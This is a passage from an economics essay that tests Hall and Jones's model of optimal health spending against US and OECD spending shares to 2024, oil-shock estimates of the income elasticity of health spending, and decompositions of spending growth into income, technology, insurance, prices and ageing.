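These large differences in spending have little effect on how long people live. Life expectancy in 2050 is about 81.5 years in all nine scenarios, compared with 85.5 if the trend from 1950 to 2000 continued. Hall and Jones suspect that returns to health spending diminish too quickly in their production function. If so, their estimates of the optimal health share are too low.

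### Why $3 million?

Hall and Jones's baseline VSL of $3 million is near the bottom of the published range. Their sixth scenario shows why they chose it. A VSL of $5 million makes the optimal health share in 2000 almost twice the actual share, while the model starts much closer to what Americans spent if the VSL is $3 million.

The drafts show that the level of the optimal health share is sensitive to the assumed VSL. The 2004 draft used a VSL of $1.25 million for 1987, taken from a study of how much time drivers saved when states raised their speed limits. At the draft's assumed growth rate, this becomes about $2.0 million in 2000. The October 2005 draft started from $2 million in 1987, or about $3.2 million in 2000, and found an optimal share of just under 20 percent in 2000 and 29 percent in 2050. Starting from $3 million in 1987, or about $4.8 million in 2000, raised those shares to 26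 and 36 percent. Each extra $1 million in the 2000 VSL added about four percentage points to that year's optimal share.

The low VSL also distinguishes this model from Jones's later work on AI. Spread over 40 years, $3 million is $75,000 per life-year. The figures in the 2004 draft imply non-health consumption of about $25,000 per person in 2000, so v was around 3, half the value Jones now uses. A v of 6 would have meant an optimal health share above 28 percent in 2000 and a VSL of about $6 million, which is higher than any Hall and Jones simulated.

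The static model does not have this difficulty. When fitted to actual spending, the 2004 version implies a value of life of $8.1 million in 2000, or $105,000 per year of a 77-year life. The full model's marginal cost for a 40-year-old is about half that, $52,000 per year. The VSL at which American spending looks optimal therefore depends heavily on how the model represents mortality, as well as on the two-thirds assumption.

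The match between the baseline and the actual share in 2000 is therefore weak evidence for the utility function. Hall and Jones chose the VSL with the spending level in mind, and any remaining gap could mean that the VSL is too high, that medicine achieves less than they assume, or that Americans really were spending too little. The growth of the share is a better test, because changing the VSL for 2000 mostly shifts the whole path, while the slope depends mainly on γ.

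In the 2005 draft, Hall and Jones also estimated γ from the growth of the VSL, using a study of American wages in which the VSL rose 1.6 times as fast as income. This gave a γ of 1.62 and an optimal health share that started higher and rose much more slowly than the actual one. The published paper drops this approach and keeps the conventional γ = 2, which gives a steeper path, closer to the historical one, but Hall and Jones no longer use evidence about the value of life to set the slope.

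### Optimal and actual spending

All these shares are recommendations. The planner faces no insurance companies, hospital bills or taxes, and the model doesn't describe how Americans decide what to spend. Using the health share to test the utility function therefore requires assuming that real institutions roughly follow what people want.

In the two drafts, Hall and Jones tested that assumption by treating actual spending as optimal in every year and for every age group, then calculating the intercept each group would need. The intercepts varied widely. Flow utility came out negative for young children and teenagers, because the country spent so little on the youngest relative to the lives it could have saved. Hall and Jones noted that these results could be read as a measure of misallocated health care rather than a feature of people's preferences. In the published paper, which uses a single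 intercept for everyone, actual and optimal spending in 2000 are similar at most ages. The main exceptions are children under five, for whom optimal spending is much higher than actual spending, and people over 80, for whom optimal spending declines with age.

One can accept the mechanism and still doubt that actual spending is close to optimal. The Incidental Economist's *Counterpoint*, a commentary on the paper, finds it plausible that richer people should spend a growing share on health. But it does not call a share of 30 percent or more optimal when health care has so many market failures, and it notes that Norway and Luxembourg are rich but spend far less on health than their income would predict.

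Taxes are another reason for caution. Chandra and Skinner (2011), in *Technology Growth and Expenditure Growth in Health Care*, build a two-period version of the same model and then add a payroll tax to fund health care. Higher tax rates discourage work, and the resulting loss grows more than proportionally with the rate. Each extra dollar of care therefore costs society more than a dollar, and this cost rises with the health share. The optimal share is then lower than in Hall and Jones's model and grows more slowly.

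### Evidence for and against

Hall and Jones's evidence for their mechanism includes research on saving that supports a γ well above 1. They took their γ from this research, so it shows that the assumption is conventional but doesn't test it on decisions about survival. They also cite an American and a Taiwanese study as suggesting that the VSL grows about twice as fast as income. This bears directly on the prediction, though their drafts gave the American estimate as an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7.

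International data provide more support. Countries with higher incomes spend proportionally more on health, and the health share has risen in nearly every advanced economy despite very different ways of paying for care. This common trend makes it unlikely that American insurance explains all of the rise. But it does not show that income is the cause, because new treatments spread across the same countries over the same decades. Hall and Jones also observe informally that, among people with desk jobs, the better paid seem to exercise more, even though their time is worth more.

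Hall and Jones discuss evidence against their model from individuals. Within the United States, people with higher incomes spend more on health, but the increase is much less than proportional. Hall and Jones reply that health insurance limits people's choices and could hide the effect of income, and they predict that careful work would find this effect.

Chandra and Skinner doubt that insurance alone could hide the effect of income that the model implies. With γ = 2, someone with an income of $200,000 should be willing to pay about 100 times as much for a given health improvement as someone with $20,000. They suggest that societies choose medical technology collectively. A hospital offers much the same treatment to all its patients, either for fairness or because a single programme pays, so everyone's care depends on one average value of life. Spending would then rise as the country gets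 richer but vary little between its rich and poor. This would reconcile the model with the data on individuals, but it also means that comparisons between individuals could not confirm the model.

The drafts contain another piece of contrary evidence that the published paper leaves out. A statistical summary of some 60 VSL studies from 10 countries found an income elasticity of only 0.5 or 0.6. With an elasticity of 0.5, the optimal health share in the static model would fall from 15.4 percent to between 11 and 12 percent when consumption doubled. In the drafts, Hall and Jones preferred the American and Taiwanese studies to this summary, partly because those studies agreed with the usual estimates of γ.

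Another explanation for the rising share is the invention of expensive new treatments. An earlier model by Jones reproduces the American trend by combining new medical technology with a transfer programme like Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. Hall and Jones regard technology as a proximate cause, because people can decline new treatments and companies would not spend so much on developing treatments that nobody valued. In their view, growing income raises the value of life, which creates the demand that makes invention worthwhile.

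That argument establishes that people must value the new treatments, but it is also consistent with a constant v if technology raised the production elasticity, η. In the formula for the health share, doubling η has exactly the same effect as doubling v, so we cannot distinguish the two using data on the share alone. A rising share therefore supports a high γ only to the extent that it was caused by income rather than by a change in what medicine can do.

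## Health spending since 1950 compared with the model's path

Hall and Jones's data ended in 2000. In their baseline scenario, the optimal health share reaches about 33 percent in 2050, and more than half of the period between those years has now passed. The actual American share kept rising until about 2010. Since then it has risen by less than one percentage point, apart from a jump during the pandemic that lasted about two years.

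### Two ways to measure the share

Hall and Jones measure health spending as a share of consumption plus government purchases. This share roughly tripled, from 5.2 percent in 1950 to 9.4 percent in 1975 and 15.4 percent in 2000. They leave out investment, including the construction of medical facilities, because they treat it as an intermediate product.

The official accounts, compiled by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), instead measure health spending as a share of GDP, and they include medical research and new buildings. The series begins in 1960, according to CMS's *Historical*. The Conversable Economist blog post *Is Healthcare Spending Leveling Out at Last* (2023) gives the share as 5 percent in 1960, 6.9 percent in 1970, 8.9 percent in 1980, 12.1 percent in 1990, 13.3 percent in 2000 and 17.2 percent in 2010.

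Hall and Jones say that leaving out investment makes hardly any difference, but their figure for 2000 is about two percentage points above the official one. If the ratio between the two measures stays the same, their 33 percent for 2050 equals 28 to 29 percent of GDP. They sometimes describe their projections as shares of GDP, which makes the predicted rise look larger than it is.

### The American share since 2010

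The figures for 2018 to 2024 come from the newest release of the accounts, which Hartman, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe in *National Health Care Spending Increased 7.2 Percent In 2024*. Those for 2012 to 2017 come from an older version, as listed in Becker's Hospital Review's *$4.3T US healthcare spend represents 18.3% of GDP*. The projections for 2025 to 2034 are the official ones, as summarized in the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*.

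| Year | Health spending as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 17.2% |
| 2012 | 17.1% |
| 2013 | 17.0% |
| 2014 | 17.1% |
| 2015 | 17.4% |
| 2016 | 17.7% |
| 2017 | 17.7% |
| 2018 | 17.6% |
| 2019 | 17.7% |
| 2020 | 19.7% |
| 2021 | 18.4% |
| 2022 | 17.6% |
| 2023 | 17.7% |
| 2024 | 18.0% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 18.4% |
| 2026 (projection) | 18.7% |
| 2034 (projection) | 20.6% |

Small movements in this table mean little because the estimates are revised. The share for 2022 was 17.3 percent when Conversable Economist reported it, 17.4 percent in a later version and 17.6 percent after CMS's latest five-yearly revision. That total change of 0.3 percentage points is more than a third of the rise from 2010 to 2024.

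The jump in 2020 had little to do with people choosing more health care. Total health spending rose 10.5 percent while GDP fell 0.8 percent. Hartman and colleagues' figures show that government public health activities more than doubled, from $109 billion to $243 billion, and that emergency loans and relief payments to providers added well over $100 billion. Personal health care spending grew only 6.3 percent. Emergency funding then declined, nominal GDP grew about 10 percent a year, and by 2022 health spending's share of GDP had returned to its 2018 level.

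The share rose again in 2023 and 2024, when health spending grew by more than 7 percent a year. CMS's *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights* attributes most of this growth to greater use of care rather than higher prices. Even so, in *National health expenditures, 2024*, a report for the American Medical Association, Hardiman (2026) describes the 2024 share as similar to those of the past decade, except 2020.

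Americans kept getting more care even while the share was flat. Between 2018 and 2024, health prices rose 15 percent and economy-wide prices rose 23 percent. Adjusted for health prices, spending per person grew by 22 percent, about twice as fast as real GDP per person. The share is still the right quantity to compare with the model because, with a constant production elasticity, optimal spending is a fixed fraction of the value of a life-year, whatever the price of care. When care gets cheaper, the same spending buys more of it.

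### Projections and the baseline

The official projection is that the share will rise by 2.6 percentage points in ten years, close to the average pace between 1960 and 2010. CRFB reports that CMS expects greater use of care and more spending on prescription drugs to drive growth at first, and health prices to rise faster than other prices later. Medicare spending is projected to grow fastest, at 7.7 percent a year, partly because the baby boom generation is reaching old age. Healthcare Economist's *How much does the US spend on health care?* (2026) describes factors that slow spending growth, including new work requirements and payment limits in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. KFF's *How Much is Health Spending Expected to Grow?* (2026) gives projected growth of 6.3 percent in 2026 and 4.7 percent in 2027.

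These forecasts can miss even in the short run. The previous round, in CMS's *NHE Fact Sheet*, projected that spending would grow 8.2 percent in 2024, but it grew 7.2 percent. Even a correct forecast would not necessarily support Hall and Jones. Their model assumes a constant number of births, so it does not predict a rise caused by the baby boom generation growing old.

Comparing the 2024 health share with the model's baseline requires measuring it the same way, as a share of consumption plus government purchases. These make up about 85 percent of American GDP, and dividing the $5.04 trillion of health spending other than investment by that amount gives 20.2 percent. Scaling the official 2024 share by the ratio of the model's measure to the official one in 2000 gives 20.8 percent.

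Hall and Jones plot their baseline but don't list its values, though other results in the paper put a lower limit on it. Their four paths, which assume different curvatures of utility, cross around 2010, and the nearly logarithmic one then falls to 23 percent in 2050, so the baseline must have been above 23 percent in about 2010. A straight line from 23 percent in 2010 to 33 percent in 2050 passes through 26 or 27 percent in 2024, about six points above the share Americans spent.

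The gap in levels could reflect the assumed VSL or too little actual spending, so the slope is more informative. On Hall and Jones's measure, the actual share rose by about one percentage point between 2010 and 2024, while the straight line rises by 3.5. The official projection for 2034 is equivalent to 23 or 24 percent on the same measure. To reach 33 percent by 2050, the share would have to rise by about 0.6 points a year after that, three times its average pace from 1950 to 2000. The nearly logarithmic path does not fit the data, because it falls throughout and the actual share has not fallen.

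Hall and Jones note that the share grew quickly in the early 1990s, flattened later in that decade and started growing again after 2000. The current pause has lasted longer, but the earlier one is a reason not to treat the current one as permanent.

### Curvature implied by the share

The formula for the optimal share, s/(1−s) = η·v, gives an estimate of γ from any change in the share if the production elasticity η is constant and income is the only cause of the change. Both are strong assumptions, and the estimates below show only what γ would be if they were true.

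For 1950 to 2000, the result is the curvature of 1.84 mentioned earlier. The steps are as follows.

1. Health spending rose from 0.052/0.948, or 0.055 times other consumption, to 0.154/0.846, or 0.182 times. That is a 3.3-fold rise, with a natural logarithm of 1.20.
2. Consumption other than health grew by 2.08 percent a year for 50 years, a 2.8-fold rise with a logarithm of 1.04.
3. With η constant, v must also have risen 3.3-fold. Since v grows by ε − 1 percent for each percent of consumption growth, ε − 1 is 1.20/1.04, or 1.15, and ε is 2.15.
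4. If v was 6 in 2000, it was 1.8 in 1950. Over that range 1/v averages 0.31, so γ is 2.15 − 0.31, or 1.84.

If consumption grew at the same rate in both halves of the period, the estimates of γ are close, at 1.82 for 1950 to 1975 and 1.86 for 1975 to 2000. The assumed value of life matters more here than it does for an elasticity measured among today's Americans, because the calculation includes years when v was low. Setting v for 2000 to 3 lowers γ to 1.55, and setting it to 12 raises γ to 2.0.

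The result is very different for the years after 2010. Between 2018 and 2022, real GDP per person rose 7.5 percent, from about $61,300 to $65,900 in 2017 dollars, and the health share was 17.6 percent in both years. Health spending grew as fast as the rest of GDP, so v did not change, ε was 1 and γ was 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

The table repeats the calculation for other periods, setting v to 6 in the last year of each. Every row except the first uses GDP minus health spending in place of consumption. Real GDP per person grew about 3.5-fold from 1960 to 2024, by 8 percent from 2000 to 2010 and by a quarter from 2010 to 2024. The last row assumes growth of 1.5 percent a year.

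| Period | Health share | Growth in other spending per person | Implied ε | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–2000 (Hall and Jones's measure) | 5.2% to 15.4% | 180% | 2.15 | 1.8 |
| 1960–2010 | 5% to 17.2% | 140% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 1960–2024 | 5% to 18.0% | 200% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 2000–2010 | 13.3% to 17.2% | 4% | 9 | 9 |
| 2010–2024 | 17.2% to 18.0% | 24% | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| 2018–2022 | 17.6% to 17.6% | 7.5% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
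| 2024–2034 (projected) | 18.0% to 20.6% | 12% | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The estimated curvature γ of 9 for 2000 to 2010 does not describe anyone's preferences. The United States had two recessions in that decade, and health spending kept growing while incomes barely did. Estimates from a single decade mostly reflect such delays in how spending responds to income, and the low estimates after 2010 may partly reverse the high one before. Periods of 50 years or more average out the delays and give a γ of about 2, even when they include the recent pause. Adding the years 2010 to 2024 to the previous half-century lowers the estimate from 2.2 to 1.9.

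The recent pause is still hard to reconcile with γ = 2 unless medicine's returns have fallen. With γ = 2, v would have risen 29 percent between 2010 and 2024. Health spending rose only 6 percent relative to other spending, so η would have to have fallen by nearly a fifth. Log utility fits those 14 years with almost no change in η, but it fits the previous 50 only if η more than tripled.

### Other rich countries

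The same rise and pause appear in other countries. *U.S. health spending is an outlier among advanced countries*, from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, gives the average annual change in health spending's share of GDP from the start of each country's data to 2017. The share rose by 0.23 percentage points a year in the United States, 0.16 in Switzerland, 0.14 in Japan and Norway, 0.13 in France and Belgium, and 0.12 in Britain, Spain, Germany and Austria. It rose in all ten countries, as Hall and Jones predict, but most of the other nine had little more than half the American rate.

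Growth in health spending across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell to around zero between 2009 and 2011 as governments cut back after the financial crisis. The OECD's *Health expenditure in relation to GDP* reports that spending then grew at about the same rate as the economy, so the average share stayed at around 8.8 percent of GDP. The American share, on the OECD's measure, was also stable at about 16.4 percent from 2009 to 2014.

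According to the OECD, its members' average health spending rose from 8.8 percent of GDP in 2019 to an estimated 9.7 percent in 2020, during the pandemic, and Britain's rose from 10.2 to 12.8 percent. By 2024 the average was 9.3 percent, with Britain at 11.1 percent, Canada at 11.3 percent and the United States at 17.2 percent, in OECD figures reported by EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Spending Reached 17.2% of GDP as Coverage Models Differ*. The average was still about half a percentage point above its 2019 level.

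Hall and Jones count the rise in health spending's share across these countries as evidence for their model. But the rise also paused across these countries, and an explanation based on rising incomes has to account for a decade in which most of their incomes grew and the average share did not.

### Health spending and income across countries

Comparing countries at one date offers another test. If the value of a life-year has an elasticity of ε and η is the same everywhere, the elasticity of health spending with respect to total income is

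ε/(1 − s + sε).

The denominator accounts for the part of any extra income that is spent on health. At the OECD's average health share of 9.3 percent and a v of 6, the predicted elasticity is just under 2 with γ = 2 and 1.15 with log utility.

Joseph Newhouse published the best-known early estimate of the income elasticity of medical spending in 1977. He compared 13 developed countries and found that income per person accounted for over 90 percent of the variation in medical spending per person, with an elasticity between 1.15 and 1.31. In 2000, Ulf-G. Gerdtham and Bengt Jönsson reviewed later research for the *Handbook of Health Economics* and concluded that the elasticity was around one or higher.

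Hall and Jones cite that review as evidence that health spending rises more than one-for-one with income, and count it in favour of their model. But log utility predicts an elasticity slightly above one. If v is 6, Newhouse's range implies a γ of roughly 1.0 to 1.2, well below Hall and Jones's 2.

Newhouse also doubted that the extra spending in richer countries bought much additional survival, and suggested that it went largely to comfort, reassurance and more precise diagnosis. If that is right, the slope reflects people's demand for those services more than the value of another year of life.

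Later researchers followed the same countries over many years, which let them separate lasting differences between countries from the effect of changes in income. In a 2010 study of 20 OECD countries from 1971 to 2004, Badi Baltagi and Francesco Moscone found an income elasticity of health spending below one. With η constant, that implies an ε below one and a γ below 0.83.

Baltagi and Moscone's method removes influences that affect all the countries together, such as the spread of new treatments. This makes sense for measuring how one country's spending responds to its own income. But if rising incomes across the rich world create the demand for new treatments, the method also removes part of the effect Hall and Jones describe. The low estimates are evidence against a strong response within each country, but they don't rule out a shared response through new technology.

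Individual countries also depart widely from any single slope. Luxembourg is one of the richest OECD members, yet the OECD reports that it spends less than 6 percent of its GDP on health, as Türkiye does. However, commuters from neighbouring countries add to Luxembourg's GDP. Norway is richer than Germany or France, but in EPI's table it spent 10.4 percent of GDP on health in 2017, compared with 11.3 percent in Germany and 11.5 percent in France.

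### Life expectancy

In Hall and Jones's simulations, American life expectancy reaches about 81.5 years in 2050, four years less than if the old trend of 1.7 years a decade had continued. A straight line from the actual 76.9 years in 2000 to 81.5 in 2050 passes through 79.1 in 2024, when the old trend would have reached 81.0.

The National Center for Health Statistics put American life expectancy at 79.0 years in 2024, almost exactly on the model's path. Life expectancy had reached 78.7 in 2010, in line with the old trend, then stalled, fell to 76.4 in 2021 and recovered. Drug overdoses caused part of the stall. Most overdose deaths count as accidents, which Hall and Jones exclude from the deaths that health spending can prevent. They suspected that their production function understated the returns to health spending, but so far Americans have lived no longer than it predicted.

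This match does little to settle the value of γ, since life expectancy in 2050 is about the same in all nine scenarios. It could still help indirectly, through η. If η has fallen by nearly a fifth since 2010, the flat share is compatible with γ = 2, and that fall might be visible in the mortality figures.

A production elasticity one-fifth lower would change life expectancy too little to detect. Between 2018 and 2024, health spending per person grew by 14 percent after adjusting for prices in the whole economy. With an elasticity of 0.030, the value that makes spending in 2000 optimal when v is 6, that growth would add 0.3 years to life expectancy. With the lower elasticity, it would add a quarter of a year. Life expectancy actually rose by 0.3 years, but the two predictions differ by less than a month, and a change in overdoses, obesity or infectious disease could easily outweigh that difference.

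The effect of a much faster decline in mortality on the test would depend on its cause. If new treatments made each extra dollar of care more productive in percentage terms, η and the optimal share would both rise at any value of γ, so a rising share would be weaker evidence for a high γ. If people lived longer because of cheap drugs or healthier habits, η might not change, and then the optimal share in the static model wouldn't either. A slower decline in mortality would make a flat share easier to reconcile with γ = 2 only if it came from lower returns to medical spending rather than from new causes of death.

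## Whether income growth caused the rise in health spending

The rise in the health share supports a high γ only if income growth caused it. National data cannot show this on their own, because incomes, insurance coverage and medical technology all grew together. Hall and Jones predicted that careful studies of units smaller than countries would find health spending rising faster than income. Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Income and Health Spending*, tested this prediction using the oil shocks of the 1970s and 1980s and found that health spending rose more slowly than income.

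### Oil prices as an income shock

A barrel of oil cost $3.35 in 1970, $37.38 in 1980 and $15.04 in 1986. These swings raised and then lowered incomes more in oil-rich places than in others. Acemoglu and colleagues divided 16 southern states into 99 local economies, each a group of counties with close economic ties. Thirty had at least one oil well that had held more than 100 million barrels.

The first step of the estimate predicts each area's income from its oil reserves multiplied by the previous year's oil price. The second measures how hospital spending moved with that predicted income between 1970 and 1990. Fixed effects for each area remove lasting differences between places, and fixed effects for each year remove anything that affected all areas equally, such as a new federal rule or an invention. The result is the effect of income, provided that hospital spending would otherwise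 have grown at similar rates in areas with and without oil. That assumption is plausible because the areas differed little in population, employment, income or hospital spending in 1970.

Oil booms also attract workers, most of them young. People under 55 spent an average of 0.6 days a year in hospital, and older people spent 2.3. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore divide both income and hospital spending by a population count that weights each age group by its use of hospitals.

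The central estimate of the income elasticity is 0.72, with a standard error of 0.21 and a 95 percent confidence interval whose upper end is 1.13. The estimate is 0.80 without the correction for migration and 0.67 with a simple per-person correction. Regressing spending directly on income, without using oil, gives an estimate close to zero, possibly because healthier areas earn more and need less care.

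Most of the extra money went into hospital payrolls. Hospitals employed a larger proportion of highly trained nurses but no more staff overall. Acemoglu and colleagues found no reliable change in admissions or beds.

If the income elasticity of health spending is below one, health spending falls as a share of income when people get richer. At an elasticity of 0.72, a one percent rise in income lowers the share by roughly 0.28 percent. Real GDP per person slightly more than doubled between 1960 and 2005, and Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that this alone would have lowered the health share from 5 percent to about 4. With the elasticity at the top of its confidence interval, income growth would have raised the share by half a percentage point, compared with an actual rise of 11 points.

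These elasticities can be converted into curvatures. If E is the income elasticity of health spending, rearranging the formula from the previous section gives

ε = E(1 − s)/(1 − sE).

With a health share s of 10 percent and v at 6, the central estimate of 0.72 implies an ε of 0.70 and a γ of 0.53. The top of the interval implies a γ of 0.98. Log utility (γ = 1) predicts an elasticity of 1.15, about at the top of the interval, and a γ of 2 predicts 1.94, more than five standard errors above the central estimate.

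The conversion assumes that the production elasticity is constant and that spending follows what residents want. Acemoglu and colleagues make neither assumption. They say their evidence doesn't directly address whether health care is a luxury in people's preferences, because American institutions also affect how spending responds to income.

They checked several other ways the estimate could mislead:

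- **Type of spending.** Hospitals account for about two-fifths of health spending. Less precise data on other kinds of care gave no sign that total spending responds more strongly to income.
- **Type of income.** The oil booms raised incomes mainly by creating jobs, while about half of national income growth came from higher pay per worker. The elasticity did not appear to rise with income, however.
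- **Ability to detect a luxury.** The same method found elasticities above one for goods such as recreation.
- **Time and place.** Using ten-year intervals barely changed the estimate, and neither did including the rest of the country.

Another problem is that many hospital patients received none of the extra income. Retirees live mainly on pensions and savings, and Medicare pays much of their hospital bills. If such patients accounted for a third of hospital spending and their care did not change, the elasticity for everyone else would be 1.08 instead of 0.72, and the implied γ would be 0.92. This matters for the central estimate, but γ would still be far below 2.

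### Does insurance hide the effect of income?

Comparisons of richer and poorer Americans also show weak income effects, but they can be misleading because illness reduces earnings and increases medical bills. A better test would use income gains unrelated to people's health. Acemoglu and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that did something similar.

The RAND Health Insurance Experiment assigned American families to different insurance plans in the 1970s. Near the end, the researchers gave some families an unexpected payment of up to $250 and found no significant change in their use of care. But the payment was small and lasted only a year, while Hall and Jones's prediction is about permanently higher income.

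In the other study, Moran and Simon (2006) used a change in Social Security rules that gave people with similar careers different pensions depending on when they were born. Among these pensioners, the income elasticity of prescription drug use was above one.

The contrast fits Hall and Jones's reply that insurance hides income effects. When an insurer pays for an operation, the patient doesn't need a higher income to have it, and a higher income may not buy a better one. Medicare did not cover most outpatient prescriptions until 2006, so many of the pensioners paid for drugs themselves, and their income mattered a great deal. But prescriptions for retired people are a narrow basis for a claim about all health care.

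Smith, Newhouse and Freeland (2009), in *Income, Insurance, and Technology*, argue that income affects health spending mainly through governments and employers, which buy care for large groups. One family's raise would then hardly affect its care, as in Chandra and Skinner's account of collective choice. This is a related reason to expect household data to show little of income's effect on health spending.

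This reply is less convincing against the oil study, which measured the effect of whole areas becoming richer. Local employers could then offer better insurance, hospitals could add services and state governments could expand public programmes. Most of the extra income came from new jobs, which in the United States often come with health insurance, so wider coverage should have raised spending further. The estimated elasticity was still below one. Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the analysis for whole states to include more of these collective responses, and estimated an elasticity of 0.55.

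Some institutional effects remain. Federal rules largely determine what Medicare covers, regardless of a region's income. Medicaid spending fell as local incomes rose, perhaps partly because people who found work no longer qualified. The estimate would not capture a decision by Congress to make public insurance more generous as the nation grew richer.

### Medicine developed for a richer country

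A regional comparison also cannot measure how much a new treatment raises spending nationwide, even if the treatment exists only because the whole country became richer. Hospitals in Texas and Tennessee can both buy a new scanner, and the year fixed effects remove any increase in spending that the two states share. Hall and Jones think companies develop expensive treatments because demand is rising, so on their account the comparison could miss the main way income growth raises health spending.

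Acemoglu and colleagues tested indirectly whether demand from richer patients leads companies to develop new technology. If it does, hospitals in areas where incomes grow quickly should also adopt technology sooner. They found no significant effect of local income on the number of technologies in use or on the number of hospitals. The estimate for technologies is reasonably precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that rules out an increase of more than about 3 percent for a 10 percent rise in income. Their separate estimates for open-heart surgery and radioisotope therapy are too imprecise to rule out large effects.

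Their second argument is theoretical. Companies direct research towards the fastest-growing markets. If health spending grows more slowly than income, other markets must be growing faster, and research should shift towards them. This argument is weak because they use the local elasticity to rule out a larger national one. As people get richer, their desire for treatments that don't yet exist may grow much stronger, even if they buy only a little more of the existing ones.

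To assess the role of federal policy, they compared Medicare spending per beneficiary, which grew 7.86 percent a year from 1975 to 2005, with total health spending per person, which grew 7.62 percent. These similar rates suggest that Congress didn't make Medicare more generous much faster than other insurers improved their coverage. This comparison would not detect the effect of new technology that raised spending on everyone.

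Smith, Newhouse and Cuckler (2022), in *Health Care Spending Growth Has Slowed*, give some idea of how large the missing effect could be, using data on 20 OECD countries from 1970 to 2019. Their income elasticity is 0.88 with fixed effects for each year, which absorb technology that all the countries share, and 1.34 without them. They attribute the difference, 0.45, to an interaction in which countries adopt new technology faster as their incomes rise.

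That figure probably overstates the effect of income. Both income and medical knowledge have grown for decades, so the income coefficient in a regression without year effects also includes the effect of inventions that would have happened anyway.

Even so, adding the full 0.45 to the oil study's central estimate gives an elasticity of 1.17 and a γ of about 1.0. Adding it to the top of the confidence interval gives a γ of 1.5. For γ to be 2, the national effect would have to add about 1.2 to the central estimate, nearly three times as much as Smith and colleagues found.

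### Technology, insurance, prices and ageing

Health economists long measured the effect of technology as a residual. They estimated how much income, insurance, prices and ageing contributed to spending growth and attributed the rest to new treatments. Newhouse did this in an influential 1992 paper, using household studies in which income had little effect on spending, and concluded that technology caused most of the growth. By the mid-1990s, 81 percent of American health economists considered it the main cause.

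Smith and colleagues (2009) gave income a larger role at the national level and lowered technology's contribution to between 27 and 48 percent of the growth in health spending since 1960. The following breakdown shows the midpoints of the ranges in their 2022 update.

| Cause | US, 1970–2019 | US, 2009–2019 | Other 19 countries, 1970–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of income | 39% | 42% | 52% |
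| Technology that interacts with income | 23% | 24% | 30% |
| Remaining technology | 16% | 5% | 2% (includes prices) |
| Ageing | 9% | 29% | 13% |
| Insurance coverage | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| Medical prices | 8% | −7% | not separated |

The estimate of how much insurance contributed to spending growth depends on how strongly patients respond to out-of-pocket prices. American patients paid 53 percent of personal health spending out of pocket in 1965 and less than 20 percent in 2005, according to the 2018 draft by Fonseca and colleagues. Smith and colleagues use a price elasticity of −0.1 from the RAND experiment, which implies that this decline had a small effect. With an elasticity of −0.18, insurance would explain 11 percent of American spending growth instead of 6 percent.

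Even the higher figure could be too low. Hospitals may buy expensive equipment because they know insurers will pay for its use, and the residual method attributes that spending to technology. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that insurance could have encouraged the development of new treatments in the United States, which then spread to other rich countries.

The price explanation comes from William Baumol. Nursing takes about as much time as it did decades ago, but hospitals have to compete for staff with industries where each worker now produces far more. Wages in health care therefore rise faster than productivity, which pushes up prices. American medical prices rose 0.9 percentage points a year faster than other prices from 1996 to 2010, but 0.3 points a year slower than other prices from then until 2019. Smith and colleagues trace the slowdown mainly to the cost of equipment, labour and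 supplies, and expect most of it to be temporary.

In Hall and Jones's model, higher prices would not raise the health share, because people would buy proportionally less care. The RAND results suggest that insured patients cut back far less than this, so rising prices can raise the share in practice.

Ageing contributed more after 2009 as the baby boom generation reached old age. Smith and colleagues allow for falling death rates at each age, which offset part of the effect because much of the cost of care comes in the last months of life. They expect ageing to add more than its historical average for about another 20 years.

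An updated version, *Health-Care Spending Growth Has Slowed* (Smith and Newhouse 2026), attributes 43 percent of the growth in American health spending to income and 35 percent to technology. In the other 19 countries, the figures are 57 and 21 percent.

Income growth can be the largest single cause of higher health spending without causing any of the rise in the health share. In the 2022 estimates, American health spending per person grew about 2.1 times as fast as income. If spending had grown only as fast as income, the share would have stayed constant, and spending growth would have been 47 percent of what it was. The direct effect of income accounts for 39 percent of the growth, which is too little to raise the share on its own.

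The next table uses the 2022 breakdown to calculate how the American share would have changed if only some of the causes had operated. Each row starts from a share of 6.9 percent in 1970, assumes that GDP per person rose 2.3-fold by 2019, and sets v to 6 in 2019. The last column gives the curvature a researcher would infer by attributing the remaining growth to income.

| Growth in health spending attributed to income | Health share in 2019 | Implied γ |
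|---|---|---|
| All of it | 17.7% | 2.2 |
| All except ageing, insurance and prices | 11.9% | 1.5 |
| The direct effect and technology that interacts with income | 9.0% | 1.2 |
| The direct effect alone | 6.0% | 0.7 |

The conventional γ of 2 therefore implies that either rising income caused nearly all the growth in health spending or the returns to medicine fell. In the first case, income must explain nearly all the growth from new technology and some of the growth that Smith and colleagues attribute to ageing, insurance and prices.

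### Decompositions from structural models

Adding up separate contributions works poorly if the causes strengthen one another. Richer people may want more care only when there are effective treatments to buy, and new treatments may sell only when people or their insurers can afford them. The model by Fonseca and colleagues allows for these interactions because the people in it choose how much to spend, save and work, and medical care affects their health and survival.

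Fonseca and colleagues explain the rise in American health spending from 1965 to 2005 very differently in the two versions of their work. In the 2018 draft, they attribute 31.5 percent of the rise to technology, 4.8 percent to insurance and 4.4 percent to income, each acting alone, and the remaining 59 percent to interactions among the three. In the published 2021 article, they attribute most of the rise to economic resources and more generous insurance, with a modest role for technology, and interactions account for at most 26.3 percent.

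Such a large reversal within the same project and over the same period shows how much these results depend on the model. The published version is more favorable to Hall and Jones, but it combines two causes that have different implications for γ. If people got more care because insurers paid for it, the growth in care doesn't show that the value of life was rising.

The draft also includes a simpler calculation of curvature. Fonseca and colleagues take Hall and Jones's utility function and assume that life expectancy rises with the logarithm of health spending and that medical technology improves by 1.5 percent a year. They then choose the preferences that match actual spending in 1965 and 2005, which gives a γ of 1.42.

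In this calculation, better technology raises the production elasticity η by about two-thirds. If η had stayed constant, matching the same data on income and spending would have required a curvature γ of 1.83. Improving medicine therefore explains part of the rise in health spending that would otherwise have to be attributed to higher curvature.

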